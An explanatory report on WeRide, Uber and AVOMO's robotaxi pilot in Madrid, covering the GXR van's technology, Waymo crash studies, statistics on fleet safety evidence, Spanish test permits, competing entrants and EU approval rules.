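The van carries more than 20 sensors. Lidars measure distances from the reflections of laser pulses, day or night. Cameras detect things lidar can't, such as the colour of a traffic light. A satellite receiver and motion sensors track the van's own position. According to WeRide, the sensors cover all sides of the van and detect objects up to 200 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, the van takes about 14 seconds to cover that distance and can brake gently to a stop in about 50 metres.

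EVMagz reported that WeRide had chosen a new main lidar for the GXR, with a range of up to 600 metres and production due to begin in the third quarter of 2026. The Madrid vans were already on the road in September, so they may well have the older equipment.

The van's computer, HPC 3.0, has two Nvidia chips and can perform up to 2,000 trillion operations per second. WeRide (2025) announced that it halved the cost of the self-driving equipment, which matters to partners who have to buy the vans.

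### One roundabout, step by step

WeRide publishes little about the GXR's software, so the example below follows the usual design of a Level 4 car. Suppose a GXR is approaching a two-lane roundabout in northern Madrid and must take the second exit. A motorcyclist behind it is about to filter past.

The software first works out where the van is. Satellite positioning alone can be wrong by several metres among tall buildings, enough to put the van in the wrong lane, so the software compares the lidar's measurements of kerbs, poles and walls with a detailed map. This reduces the error to centimetres. The map also shows the roundabout's lanes, give-way line and exits.

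Perception software then combines the sensor data to list the type, position and speed of each object around the van. The van has slowed to 20 km/h, and the motorcyclist is 20 metres behind it, travelling at 45 km/h, so the motorcycle will draw level in about three seconds. A motorcycle is harder to track than a car because it is narrow and can disappear behind another vehicle.

Prediction software estimates what each road user will do next. It might give the motorcyclist an 80% chance of passing on the left and staying in the roundabout, and a 20% chance of cutting across the van's path to take the same exit. A system that planned only for the likelier outcome would be unprepared one time in five.

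Planning software compares many possible paths for the next few seconds. It discards those that could lead to a collision and scores the rest on progress, comfort and compliance with traffic law. Here the best plan is probably to give way to traffic already in the roundabout, enter slowly, and wait for the motorcycle to pass before moving towards the exit. Control software turns the plan into steering and braking commands. The cycle repeats several times a second, so if the motorcyclist swerves, the software makes a new plan almost at once.

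However, if the software treated every unlikely movement as a serious threat, the van would wait indefinitely at a busy roundabout, and impatient drivers behind it might do something dangerous. Developers have to adjust the software's level of caution for local driving habits, and a setting that works in Abu Dhabi may be too cautious or not cautious enough in Madrid.

WeRide merges perception, prediction and planning into a single AI model in WRD 3.0, its product for ordinary cars. The GXR may use a similar approach. A merged model can drive more smoothly, but engineers find it harder to work out which part of the process caused a mistake.

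### Backup systems and remote help

A Level 4 van must be able to handle its own failures. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the GXR has backups for its steering, computing and braking, so that no single fault disables it. WeRide says the van has eight backup systems in all.

How the van should respond depends on what has failed and where. After losing one camera, it could usually finish its journey at a lower speed, because other sensors cover much of the same area. If the main computer failed in the roundabout, the backup would have to take over, leave at the next exit and park the van somewhere safe. A van that could no longer follow its lane would have to brake where it was and switch on its hazard lights. Stopping there could cause a rear-end collision, but driving on would be more dangerous.

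WeRide says that the design of HPC 3.0 meets ASIL-D, the strictest level in ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars. That claim concerns faulty parts, so it offers little reassurance about a van whose parts all work but whose software misjudges a motorcyclist. Engineers treat that problem separately, as "safety of the intended functionality", and WeRide's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) lists it among the risks that trigger a recall assessment.

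Remote operators help with situations that are confusing but not urgent, such as a blocked exit. *WeRide in Guangzhou* (Herger, 2026) includes photographs of the company's remote system and explains that staff use it to monitor the cars, not to drive them. A remote operator could not react in time to a motorcyclist who swerves one metre in front of the bumper, so the car has to handle such emergencies alone, with or without a mobile connection.

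### Preparing the vans for a new city

Preparation starts with the detailed map. Specialists drive the vans manually along every street in the test zone, usually more than once, while the sensors record. Software combines the recordings into a three-dimensional model, and people check it and label details such as which traffic light applies to which lane or where a bus lane begins. Roadworks and new markings make parts of the map out of date, so it needs continual updating.

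At the end of 2025, WeRide employed 829 research engineers and 2,694 staff to process research data. Its policy is to blur faces and number plates and to store data in the country or region where the cars operate.

In route validation, the van drives itself while the specialist watches. Engineers then examine each takeover, hard braking and awkward pause. They may correct the map, change the software or exclude a street from the operational design domain. A company under pressure to open on time can always exclude more streets, which is one reason the first public area may be smaller than the test zone.

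Engineers can also replay an incident in GENESIS, WeRide's simulator, which reconstructs city streets and fills them with hundreds of simulated road users. The engineers could make the motorcyclist faster, for example, or add a second one. *From Physical AI to Scaled Deployment* (2026), a company announcement, describes GENESIS and an AI model called WITT as the two halves of WeRide's development process. Simulation allows thousands of repetitions without risk, but the results are useful only if the simulated motorcyclists ride like those in Madrid.

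Readiness tests cover the parts of the service other than driving. The partners have to find legal places to stop for passengers, practise recovering a stranded van, and make sure the police and fire brigade know how to disable the vans.

### What the crash studies of Waymo found

The best evidence on robotaxi safety comes from Waymo in the United States, where companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency. Waymo also publishes how far its driverless cars travel, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Most of its competitors do not release that distance.

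The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, carried out an independent study of Waymo's driverless cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million miles (80 million km) of driverless Waymo travel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. It excluded motorways because Waymo did not yet use them without a driver.

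The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report every scrape, while human drivers often don't report even serious damage. The three researchers therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They counted 159 such crashes, including doubtful cases, among the 736 from all companies. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of the 159.

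Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' rate, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. In the table, a ratio of 1 means the same rate as human drivers. The range shows the uncertainty from small numbers.

| Type of crash | Driverless Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With injuries | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Hitting the car in front (two vehicles) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
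| Being hit from behind (two vehicles) | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side or angle collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| With a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

The overall result is strong, since even the top of the range is 60% below the human rate. The improvement is largest in crashes where the driver of the striking car is usually at fault. The figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are too uncertain to support any conclusion on their own.

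Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers a much longer distance, 271 million driverless miles (437 million km) up to June 2026. By the company's calculation, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. They had 8 injury crashes with motorcyclists where Waymo expected 43 from human drivers, 9 with cyclists instead of 65, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end collisions, which make up about half of the remaining injury crashes. A robotaxi can do less to prevent being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the car in front.

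The IIHS study found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers in Austin, but this was based on two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re had similar results. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

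### Objections to the Waymo results

Waymo's employees, who have an interest in the outcome, wrote many of the studies of its cars. The company replies that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download its data and repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is a better answer to this concern, although it relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on the companies' own descriptions of their crashes. An error in the mileage is unlikely to explain the result, because Waymo would have had to overstate the distance about threefold to hide a crash rate equal to that of human drivers.

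The companies' crash descriptions are a more serious weakness. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used an AI model to classify robotaxi crashes from these texts. The recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of them. The companies' wording seems to have led the model to miss the robotaxi's role. Jang therefore used the contact points for that part of the analysis, and still found that driverless cars were hit from behind far more often than they hit others from behind. Human readers may be harder to mislead than a model, but the IIHS researchers also had to judge severity from texts that were often vague or partly blacked out.

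Critics also object to the comparison with average human drivers, who include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this standard far too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover. Swiss Re partly addresses the objection with a comparison to people driving the newest cars, in which Waymo still had 86% fewer damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. A comparison with professional drivers would be the most useful for Madrid, where passengers would otherwise take a taxi, but Waymo says no public data exist for it.

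The estimated safety benefit also depends heavily on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an allowance for unreported crashes, but this raises it by only about half. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from geography. Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most, while the IIHS averaged a whole region that includes Oakland and other quieter places.

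Waymo's approach is reasonable, but its results should also be checked against a less favourable baseline. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all cities combined. This is still 55% below the IIHS figure of 1.49 for human drivers, even though Waymo's count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never report.

Robotaxis often travel empty, which exaggerates the benefit in the injury figures because there are fewer people on board to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study. But Waymo points out that airbags inflate in an empty car too, and crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

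Deaths are so rare that even these distances provide little evidence about how often they occur. At the human rate in the IIHS study, about one fatal crash would be expected in 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, which could easily have been luck. About six would be expected over 271 million miles, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. It cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulation was Waymo's own and covered only one American suburb.

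Despite these objections, Waymo's driverless cars almost certainly crash less often than human drivers in the cities where they operate, though exactly how much less often is debatable.

### Why WeRide can't borrow Waymo's record

Waymo's results come from its own combination of sensors, software, maps, remote staff and rules for releasing new versions, and WeRide has its own version of each. Both companies' cars are labelled "Level 4", but that label doesn't measure safety. Teoh and colleagues write that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo in new cities, which will include Madrid when Waymo arrives there. Quartz (2026) reported a similar reservation from analysts, who noted that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

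One company's safety record can be a poor guide to another's, as Waymo's was to Cruise's. Cruise, a former subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo both ran driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to report to the police, against 18% of Waymo's. These percentages are not crash rates, because the researchers had no comparable mileage for Cruise, and the two companies drove at different times and places. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

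Jang's study covers every company that reports crashes in the United States and finds some common patterns. Single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, and so do crashes in which one car turns across the path of another. However, these shares don't measure how often a company's cars crash, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type as another would have the same shares. Waymo also accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones.

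### What WeRide has published

WeRide's main safety claim is that its robotaxis operated on public roads for more than 2,200 days, from November 2019 to the end of 2025, with "no regulatory discipline for autonomous driving system failure". The company calls this the best safety performance among its peers. It also reported no product recalls in 2025 and aims to make its robotaxis more than ten times safer than the average human driver.

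The claim counts only penalties, so a crash doesn't affect it unless a regulator punishes the company and blames the driving system. The number of days also doesn't measure how much the cars drove, because a day with ten cars on the road counts as much as a day with a thousand. WeRide does not give the number of crashes, injuries or operator takeovers for the period the claim covers. Without these figures, outsiders cannot check whether the company is ahead of its peers or how close it is to the tenfold target.

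WeRide's financial reports give far more detail about its business than about safety. In August 2026, it published the average and peak number of rides per car and the growth in registered users, so it evidently collects detailed data on its fleet. WeRide was more cautious in its annual report for 2025 than in its publicity, telling investors that the technology still needed improvement in bad weather and unexpected situations, that the company had limited experience of operating at a large scale, and that it might not achieve "sufficiently safe" performance. Companies list a wide range of risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not an admission that the cars are unsafe.

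News reports contain little information about the cars' safety. On 12 November 2025, a WeRide test car and a human-driven car collided during DRIFTx, a transport technology event in Abu Dhabi. Automacha's *WeRide Autonomous Test Vehicle Accident In Dubai*, whose title names the wrong emirate, reported severe damage to the side of the test car but no injuries. The other driver had apparently changed lanes without signalling. Mid-East.Info's *WeRide Autonomous Vehicle Involved in Minor Collision at Abu Dhabi DRIFTx 2025* gave a similar account from eyewitnesses and added that the test car detected the other vehicle but had too little time to avoid it.

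If these accounts are right, the human driver caused the collision. Like the Madrid roundabout, it still involved reacting to someone who moves in from the side. A single incident can't show whether WeRide's system does this well or badly.

### What 20 cars can prove

The Madrid fleet will produce its own safety record, but a small fleet needs a very long time to show that it is safe. If each of the 20 vans drives 200 km a day for 100 days, roughly the time between the September permit and the end of the year, the fleet will cover 400,000 km. That distance would be too short to show that the vans are safe, even if none of them had a crash with injuries.

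The true crash rate could still be well above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the probability of having none over a distance *d* is e^(−*rd*). The highest rate that is still compatible with the clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%. That happens when *rd* is about 3, so the upper limit is 3 divided by the distance:

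3 / 400,000 km = 7.5 injury crashes per million km

The IIHS figure for human drivers is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.93 per million km. Even if the vans covered 400,000 km in Madrid without an injury crash, they could still be eight times as dangerous as human drivers. Average human drivers would have a 69% chance of matching that record, and a system three times as dangerous would have a 33% chance. The human figure comes from American cities, and a Spanish one could differ, but it would have to be eight times as high before a perfect record could show that the vans were at least as safe as human drivers.

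The same formula gives the time a fleet would need, without a single such crash, to show that it is no worse than human drivers:

| Fleet, at 200 km per van per day | Injury crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 vans | 2.2 years | 150 years |
| 100 vans | 5 months | 30 years |
| 300 vans | 8 weeks | 10 years |

One crash would lengthen these times by more than half. But it wouldn't prove that the vans were dangerous, since human drivers would have about a one in three chance of at least one injury crash over the first 400,000 km.

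Every van will have a safety operator during the first months in Madrid, so the crash record from that period will measure how safe the software and the operator are together. If the software misses a motorcyclist and the operator brakes in time, the record will show no crash, although the same error could cause one in a driverless van.

Among the more serious American crashes in the IIHS study, the robotaxi was the striking vehicle in 17 of 105 cases with nobody in the driver's seat, but in only 4 of 53 with a driver on board. Operators may have prevented some of the crashes that the software would have caused, but the numbers are small, and the companies and streets differed between the two groups.

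Operators can also fail, because watching a system that almost never makes a mistake is dull and their attention drifts. In 2018, a test car from Uber's former self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Arizona with an operator in the driver's seat.

Takeovers are more informative than crashes at this stage because they happen much more often. For each one, engineers can simulate what the van would have done if the operator had not stepped in. If operators took over 40 times in 400,000 km, and simulations showed that two of those takeovers prevented an injury, the software's injury rate without an operator would be about 5 per million km. This estimate depends on the quality of the simulator and on whether operators reported every takeover. The DGT will receive some of the raw figures in the companies' half-yearly reports, but may not publish them.

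The decision to remove the operators in Madrid will therefore have to be based mostly on evidence from elsewhere. WeRide says its Level 4 vehicles of all kinds have driven more than 55 million km on public roads. To show that it meets its tenfold target for injury crashes, it would need to drive about 32 million km without one, so it may already have driven far enough to test whether it does. For that test, it would have to publish the number of crashes over the full distance, separating robotaxis from street sweepers and driverless kilometres from supervised ones.

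## The Madrid project from June to December 2026

WeRide, Uber and AVOMO obtained a permit to test their Madrid service just over three months after announcing it. Almost three months later, their vans had apparently still not carried any members of the public.

### The June announcement

On 2 June 2026 the three companies promised in a joint statement to start Spain's first commercial robotaxi pilot later that year. Trained safety operators would stay in the cars at first. Current Spanish rules, which Xinhua gave as the reason, only partly explain this, because the DGT can permit tests with an empty driver's seat in phase 3 of its programme. The partners would probably have started with operators anyway, as WeRide did in Abu Dhabi and Dubai.

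In the longer term, the companies were "committed to adding hundreds of robotaxis as key performance milestones are met", according to selfdrivingcars360's *WeRide, Uber & Avomo plan robotaxis for Madrid*. They did not publish the milestones, so outsiders cannot tell when the expansion is due or whether it is late. The most important milestone is presumably permission to remove the operators, because a fleet of several hundred supervised cars would lose money.

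According to the statement, AVOMO would also oversee regulatory compliance in Spain, in addition to charging and cleaning the cars. WeRide would supply the vehicles and the driving technology.

Tony Han, WeRide's chief executive, told Xinhua that Spain was the company's fifth European market. WeRide seems to count a country as a market well before the public can book rides there. For example, TNW reported that the company entered Denmark in August with a plan for robotaxis in 2027.

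### The permit of 10 September

The partners announced their test permit on 10 September. *Madrid se prepara para los robotaxis* (Luis A., 2026) reports that the DGT's public register lists it as FVA-02/2026. The entry covers 20 Level 4 vehicles and is in the name of AVOMO Cars, with a link to WeRide and Uber.

The permit applicant is legally responsible for safe operation. If AVOMO was the applicant, as the entry suggests, a Spanish fleet operator is accountable to the authority for cars that run on a Chinese company's software. Permits are not transferable, so WeRide and Uber presumably could not replace AVOMO without a new application.

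Awan reported that the permit covers only preparatory work, with a specialist in each of the 20 vans. Readiness tests might well include practice rides with employees in the back, so seeing passengers in a van would not prove that the service had opened. The DGT requires each test vehicle to carry a badge with its number plate and permit number, so anyone who sees one can find out whose it is.

The companies called this Spain's first national permit for Level 4 autonomous passenger vehicles. Months earlier, however, EVMagz had found two autonomous Renault shuttles and three cars from the British developer Wayve on the DGT's list. EVMagz did not give their levels of automation. If the shuttles were Level 4, the companies' claim is true only if a shuttle doesn't count as a "passenger vehicle".

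The companies also exaggerated when they described the permit as a benchmark for certifying and commercialising such vehicles across the region. It allows tests of 20 identified vans, but it is not a type approval, which would let a manufacturer sell the model throughout the European Union. Other countries may accept the permit as evidence, as Spain does with foreign test permits, but each would make its own decision.

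### Which test phase the vans are in

Luis A. gives no phase for the permit in his account of the register. The number of vans suggests phase 3, the pre-deployment phase.

The partners' permit for 20 vans is more likely to be for phase 3 than phase 2. Phase 2 allows ten vehicles to drive at the same time, so the partners could hold a phase 2 permit and keep half of the vans parked, but that would be a strange choice for companies with a deadline less than four months away. Lamor also reported that the partners had put about twenty vans on the streets, although he did not say how many were out at once. The same reasoning suggests that Waymo's permit for 16 cars is more likely to be for phase 3.

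Phase 3 would let the partners go further than they have announced. EVMagz and Luis A. both report that an on-board operator is optional in this phase and a remote operator is mandatory. But under the instruction itself, the DGT decides whether to require a remote operator. If the DGT always requires one, every driverless test car in Spain will have someone who legally counts as its driver.

However, an individual permit can be narrower than its phase allows. The partners have said that every van will carry a specialist, and nothing suggests that they have asked the DGT for permission to operate without one.

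The test plan matters more for the opening than the phase does. The DGT's guide asks applicants for a plan that might include, for example, an initial mapping stage, an operating stage and public passengers. A single permit can therefore cover all three. If the Madrid plan included public passengers, the partners may already have the DGT's permission for a free pilot; otherwise, they would presumably have to go back to the DGT. The companies have not published the plan, which is perhaps the most useful document that outsiders lack.

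### The regional government's claim to be first in Europe

On the day of the permit, Isabel Díaz Ayuso, president of the Madrid region, told the regional parliament that Madrid would launch a project of autonomous cars and taxis before the end of the year. It would be the first region in Europe to do so, according to Gacetín Madrid's *Ayuso anuncia que Madrid será la primera región europea con servicio de coches* (2026). In the headline of its press release, the Comunidad de Madrid (2026) went slightly further and promised Europe's first "service" of this kind, not just a project.

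As a claim about services, this was already wrong, because the Zagreb service had opened in April, five months before the speech. WeRide's own public service near Zurich is another counterexample. Its cars still carry safety operators, but the Madrid vans will too.

The claim might be true in a narrower sense. Ayuso spoke of a "project", and her government wants software developers, fleet operators, VTC companies (VTC is the Spanish licence class for hired cars with a driver) and representatives of the taxi trade to take part. Madrid could be the first European region to organise a scheme with all of these groups, though few people who read the headline would have understood the claim that way.

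The terms of the regional pilot are more informative than the boast:

- It would start on an experimental basis in the last quarter of 2026, in places such as Alcobendas and the capital.
- It would run for two years, with the possibility of an extension.
- The vehicles would have the authorisation they need to carry passengers.
- The government would not grant any new taxi licences or VTC authorisations for it.

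The regional government evidently expects the cars to carry passengers, not just collect data. It also seems to expect the operators to use existing licences, since it will not create more. The start date matches the companies' target, but this is weak confirmation because the government is one of their partners and probably took the date from them.

The regional government supported its plan with safety evidence from more than 20 cities, 20 million trips and about 322 million kilometres of driving. That distance is almost exactly 200 million miles, which suggests an American source. The source is probably Waymo, whose driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by June. The figure cannot describe WeRide alone, because its Level 4 vehicles have driven only about 55 million kilometres. The government therefore appears to have relied largely on a competitor's safety record to argue for a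 pilot that WeRide would open.

Rueda adds that the region has authorised an initial deployment of up to 100 autonomous vehicles. This number may be unreliable, since it comes from a small explainer site and the DGT, not the region, authorises tests on public roads. By late October the DGT had authorised 36 robotaxis in Madrid. The 100 vehicles may be a limit for the regional pilot. If so, and if three operators had to share it, WeRide could not put "hundreds" of cars on the road until the government raised the limit.

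### The first test area

According to Lamor, the vans began work within days of the permit, in the 25 square kilometres between Alcobendas and Hortaleza. Rueda reports that they were also around Arturo Soria, a long avenue in the north-east of the city.

The zone is small compared with the city of Madrid, which covers about 600 square kilometres. It excludes the historic centre, where the streets are narrow and crowded with pedestrians. The partners had spoken of "high-demand areas" in Greater Madrid. The northern suburbs have offices and well-off residents, but visitors would look for taxis elsewhere first. The zone is still a sensible place to start, because mistakes are less likely on wide, modern roads.

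Collecting the data for a map of this zone should not take long. Suppose that it has 15 km of streets per square kilometre, which is a guess, and that each van drives 200 km a day, as in the earlier safety calculation:

Streets to map: 25 × 15 km = 375 km, or 750 km in both directions

Fleet distance: 20 × 200 km = 4,000 km a day

The fleet could drive every street in both directions about five times a day. Even if the true rate were several times lower, the vans would record the whole zone within a week or two. People then check and label the map, and engineers study each takeover. This work is slower, and more vans would not speed it up much.

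The zone's size also limits its value to passengers, because a robotaxi can only serve trips that begin and end inside it. If the zone were a square, each side would be 5 km long, the longest possible trip would be about 7 km in a straight line, and two random points would be 2.6 km apart on average. The real zone is probably longer and narrower, which would allow somewhat longer trips. Still, most Uber customers in Alcobendas who want to go to the centre of Madrid would need a car with a human driver.

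A service limited to this zone could open sooner than a citywide one and would still count as a launch, but the partners would learn little from it about demand. WeRide's paid driverless service in the Huangpu district of Guangzhou covered an area six times as large in late 2025.

### The companies' date and the DGT's warning

Ten days after the companies confirmed their year-end date, Lamor reported the DGT's warning that reaching the market would take a long time. The companies then had less than 15 weeks left to launch.

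Both statements can be true. The DGT may have been thinking of the market as a whole, with driverless cars on sale or in regular service, while the companies were planning a small supervised operation. In that case, the vans could carry their first passengers in December and still not be allowed to drive without a specialist for years. But if the DGT meant that any paid service was far off, the companies' date was unrealistic from the start.

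The warning deserves more weight than an ordinary sceptical comment because the DGT controls part of the process, and its prediction partly reflects how fast it intends to move. The companies know more about the state of their maps and software, but they also benefit from announcing an early date, which attracts customers, partners and investors. A delay does them little harm if they attached conditions to that date.

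The international law firm CMS writes in a guide to autonomous vehicle law that Spain does not currently allow commercial uses of automated vehicles above Level 2, which supports the more cautious view. The guide is undated and may be older than the Madrid permit, so it can't settle the matter.

Frank McCleary of the consultancy Arthur D. Little was more optimistic. He told the transport news site Zag Daily in October that European regulators were starting to create "credible pathways" to commercial service instead of endless isolated pilots (Browning, 2026, *Waymo joins Uber and WeRide in Madrid robotaxi race*). He expected Madrid to test whether the business works, and London to test what the technology can do. Spain has created a clear path to a test permit, and the DGT has used it. But McCleary's argument also requires a path from that permit to paying passengers, which no robotaxi company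 had yet completed in Spain in October.

### Waymo and Bolt

On 20 October Waymo announced that it would come to Madrid, its first market in Spain. It plans to start by having specialists manually drive electric Jaguar I-PACE cars in the capital, Alcobendas and Getafe, a town to the south. The cars will then drive themselves, first with a specialist behind the wheel and finally without one. Waymo expects to drive by day and night and to add other municipalities later.

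The DGT's register lists Waymo's permit as FVA-03/2026, for 16 vehicles. If the DGT numbers its permits in order, Waymo's came directly after AVOMO's, and the DGT had issued only three that year by late October. Waymo said publicly that it was not yet offering rides in Madrid. A week later, M.G. (2026) wrote in *Los coches autónomos en Madrid arrancan con conductor* that Waymo would have its first users in 2027.

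Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company that competes with Uber in Europe, followed on 21 October. It will use cars from the American manufacturer Lucid, with sensors, computers and driving software from the chip company Nvidia. Bolt had probably been preparing the agreement for months, because companies do not usually negotiate with a carmaker and a chip designer quickly. Rueda, however, presents it as a response to Waymo, which would fit the timing.

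Bolt is also much further from carrying passengers than the other two. Luis A. says its programme will begin in 2027 by collecting data to develop and validate the driving system, so Rueda's date of 2027 for commercial service seems far too early for Bolt. The company's wider aim is to prepare for a fleet of at least 25,000 vehicles.

| | AVOMO, WeRide and Uber | Waymo | Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of Madrid plans | 2 June | 20 October | 21 October |
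| DGT test permit | FVA-02/2026 | FVA-03/2026 | None reported |
| Authorised vehicles | 20 | 16 | None reported |
| Vehicle | WeRide GXR van | Jaguar I-PACE | Lucid |
| First stage | Mapping and tests with a specialist on board | Manual driving | Data collection from 2027 |
| First passengers | Planned by the end of 2026, with a specialist on board | Planned for 2027 | No firm date |

The WeRide partnership announced its plans more than four months before Waymo did, and started work on the streets about six weeks or more before it. The partnership could miss its deadline by a few months and still open Spain's first paid robotaxi service, which gives the partners some room to wait for an approval or a better map.

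It's quite possible that WeRide will be the first to charge passengers in Madrid and Waymo the first to run cars there without a specialist in the driver's seat. Browning reports that Waymo plans fully autonomous rides in Madrid in 2027, whereas the WeRide partnership has given no date for that stage. Waymo also has a far stronger published safety record to show the DGT. However, Waymo's date is also a target, and it depends on permits that the company does not yet have.

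Waymo and Uber are competitors in Madrid but partners elsewhere. According to Rueda, Waymo will offer its Madrid rides through its own app, so it won't need Uber to find passengers. In Texas and Georgia, however, Uber customers can ride in Waymo's cars. AVOMO looks after robotaxis for Uber in Austin and Atlanta, so its American experience presumably comes largely from Waymo's cars. That experience should help with charging, cleaning and dispatch, but the staff in Madrid will have to learn how a different vehicle fails.

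### Where the project stood in early December

As of 5 December 2026, there were no reports of members of the public riding in the Madrid vans, either free or for a fare. The latest public description of the work was in WeRide's November results. In October, Monika had described the project as moving towards deployment, but she did not say that the service had opened.

Quarterly results mostly cover past work, so the vans may have been further along by late November than WeRide's description suggests. Route validation could have begun in one part of the zone while people were still labelling the map of another part. But if WeRide had been about to open its first service in a new country, it would have had good reason to tell its investors, and it gave them no opening date.

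On 2 December, El Español's opinion article *La automatización de los vehículos para el sector del taxi no admite atajos* (2026) still described Madrid as being on the threshold of a historic change in urban transport. It referred to the regional government's decision to promote a pilot project and called for regulation without delay. An opinion article is not the best evidence of what was happening on the streets of Hortaleza, but this one is about robotaxis and taxis in Madrid, and its author would have been unlikely to overlook a service that had already opened.

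The lack of news is fairly strong evidence that there was no public launch. WeRide, Uber, AVOMO and the regional government have all publicised much smaller steps, such as the permit, and each would want credit for the first ride. Waymo's arrival also gave Spanish journalists a reason to follow robotaxis closely.

A private trial would be easier to miss, because the partners could have given rides to employees or a few invited guests without telling the press, and the DGT's first half-yearly report on the vans was not yet due. Such rides would help the partners prepare but would not meet their target of opening a commercial service. On 5 December they had 26 days left to do that.

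## What the law requires before passengers can pay

The DGT's permit allows the partners to test 20 vans on public roads, but not to carry paying passengers. A robotaxi that charges fares must meet three sets of rules. The European Union decides which vehicles manufacturers may sell and register, the Spanish state sets the traffic rules, including who or what may drive, and the Madrid region and its municipalities license taxis and VTC cars.

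A paid service needs both a van that is allowed on the road and a company with a transport licence. Different authorities grant these permissions, so even full European approval of the van would not replace the licence. Rueda adds that Europe has no unified rules for the commercial operation of Level 4 cars. The lack of such rules did not prevent a paid service in Zagreb, where the same European vehicle rules apply, so the main obstacles to a supervised service in Madrid are probably Spanish rather than European.

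### European approval of the vehicle

Before a manufacturer can sell a car model throughout the EU, an approval authority in one member state must certify that it meets the technical rules. Many of those rules were written for cars that a human steers and brakes. In 2022 the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which created an approval procedure for vehicles that drive themselves. It covers only certain uses, including carrying passengers within a predefined area, as a robotaxi does.

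The authority, or a technical service working for it, checks how the driving system handles ordinary traffic, critical situations and its own failures, and how the manufacturer manages safety. The system must not create an "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable transport services. For a robotaxi, the natural comparison is with taxis and other hired cars, which could be a harder test than a comparison with all motorists. The definition sets no maximum crash rate.

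Approved vehicles may depart from some ordinary technical rules, but only as a "small series", which limits registrations to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year across the EU. That is enough for the first 20 vans in Madrid, or even several hundred, but the limit would matter if WeRide wanted to use the GXR all over Europe. WeRide expects a car to last five to seven years, so at most 7,500 to 10,500 vehicles of one type could be in service at once. Bolt could not reach its planned 25,000 vehicles in the EU under this limit with a single type that wore out as quickly.

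The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. Its *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/481 de la Comisión* (2026) concluded that large-scale deployment had become possible and that the Commission could start to lift the limit, beginning with automated parking. Parking systems can already meet the United Nations rules on steering and braking, so they no longer need the exceptions. The amendment adds safety requirements for them, including a top speed of 30 km/h and a duty to avoid colliding with anything in the vehicle's path.

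Robotaxis remain subject to the limit, but the amendment does affect them by requiring a manufacturer to make safety agreements with any organisation that helps to develop, build or deploy its driving system. If WeRide applied for approval of the GXR, it would presumably need such agreements with Farizon, which builds the van, and with AVOMO.

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global framework for automated driving systems, according to Radiocable's *Los vehículos sin conductor tendrán por 1ª vez reglas de seguridad comunes* (2026). Under it, manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, test them rigorously and monitor them once they are on the road. UN vehicle regulations normally take at least six months to enter into force, so this one is unlikely to help WeRide before the end of the year.

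WeRide does not appear to have announced a European approval for the GXR's driving system, and it probably has none. The DGT's permit covers vehicles still under development, so WeRide doesn't need the approval for its tests, but it would need it to register the vans for an ordinary driverless service.

A test permit is probably a better basis for the service than European approval while the partners want a safety operator ready to take the wheel. The GXR has a driver's seat, so the European regulation would class it as a "dual mode" vehicle, which may switch between manual and automated driving only when stationary. But a safety operator must be able to take over while the van is moving, and the DGT's assessors test this. An approved GXR would therefore have to work differently from the vans now in Madrid.

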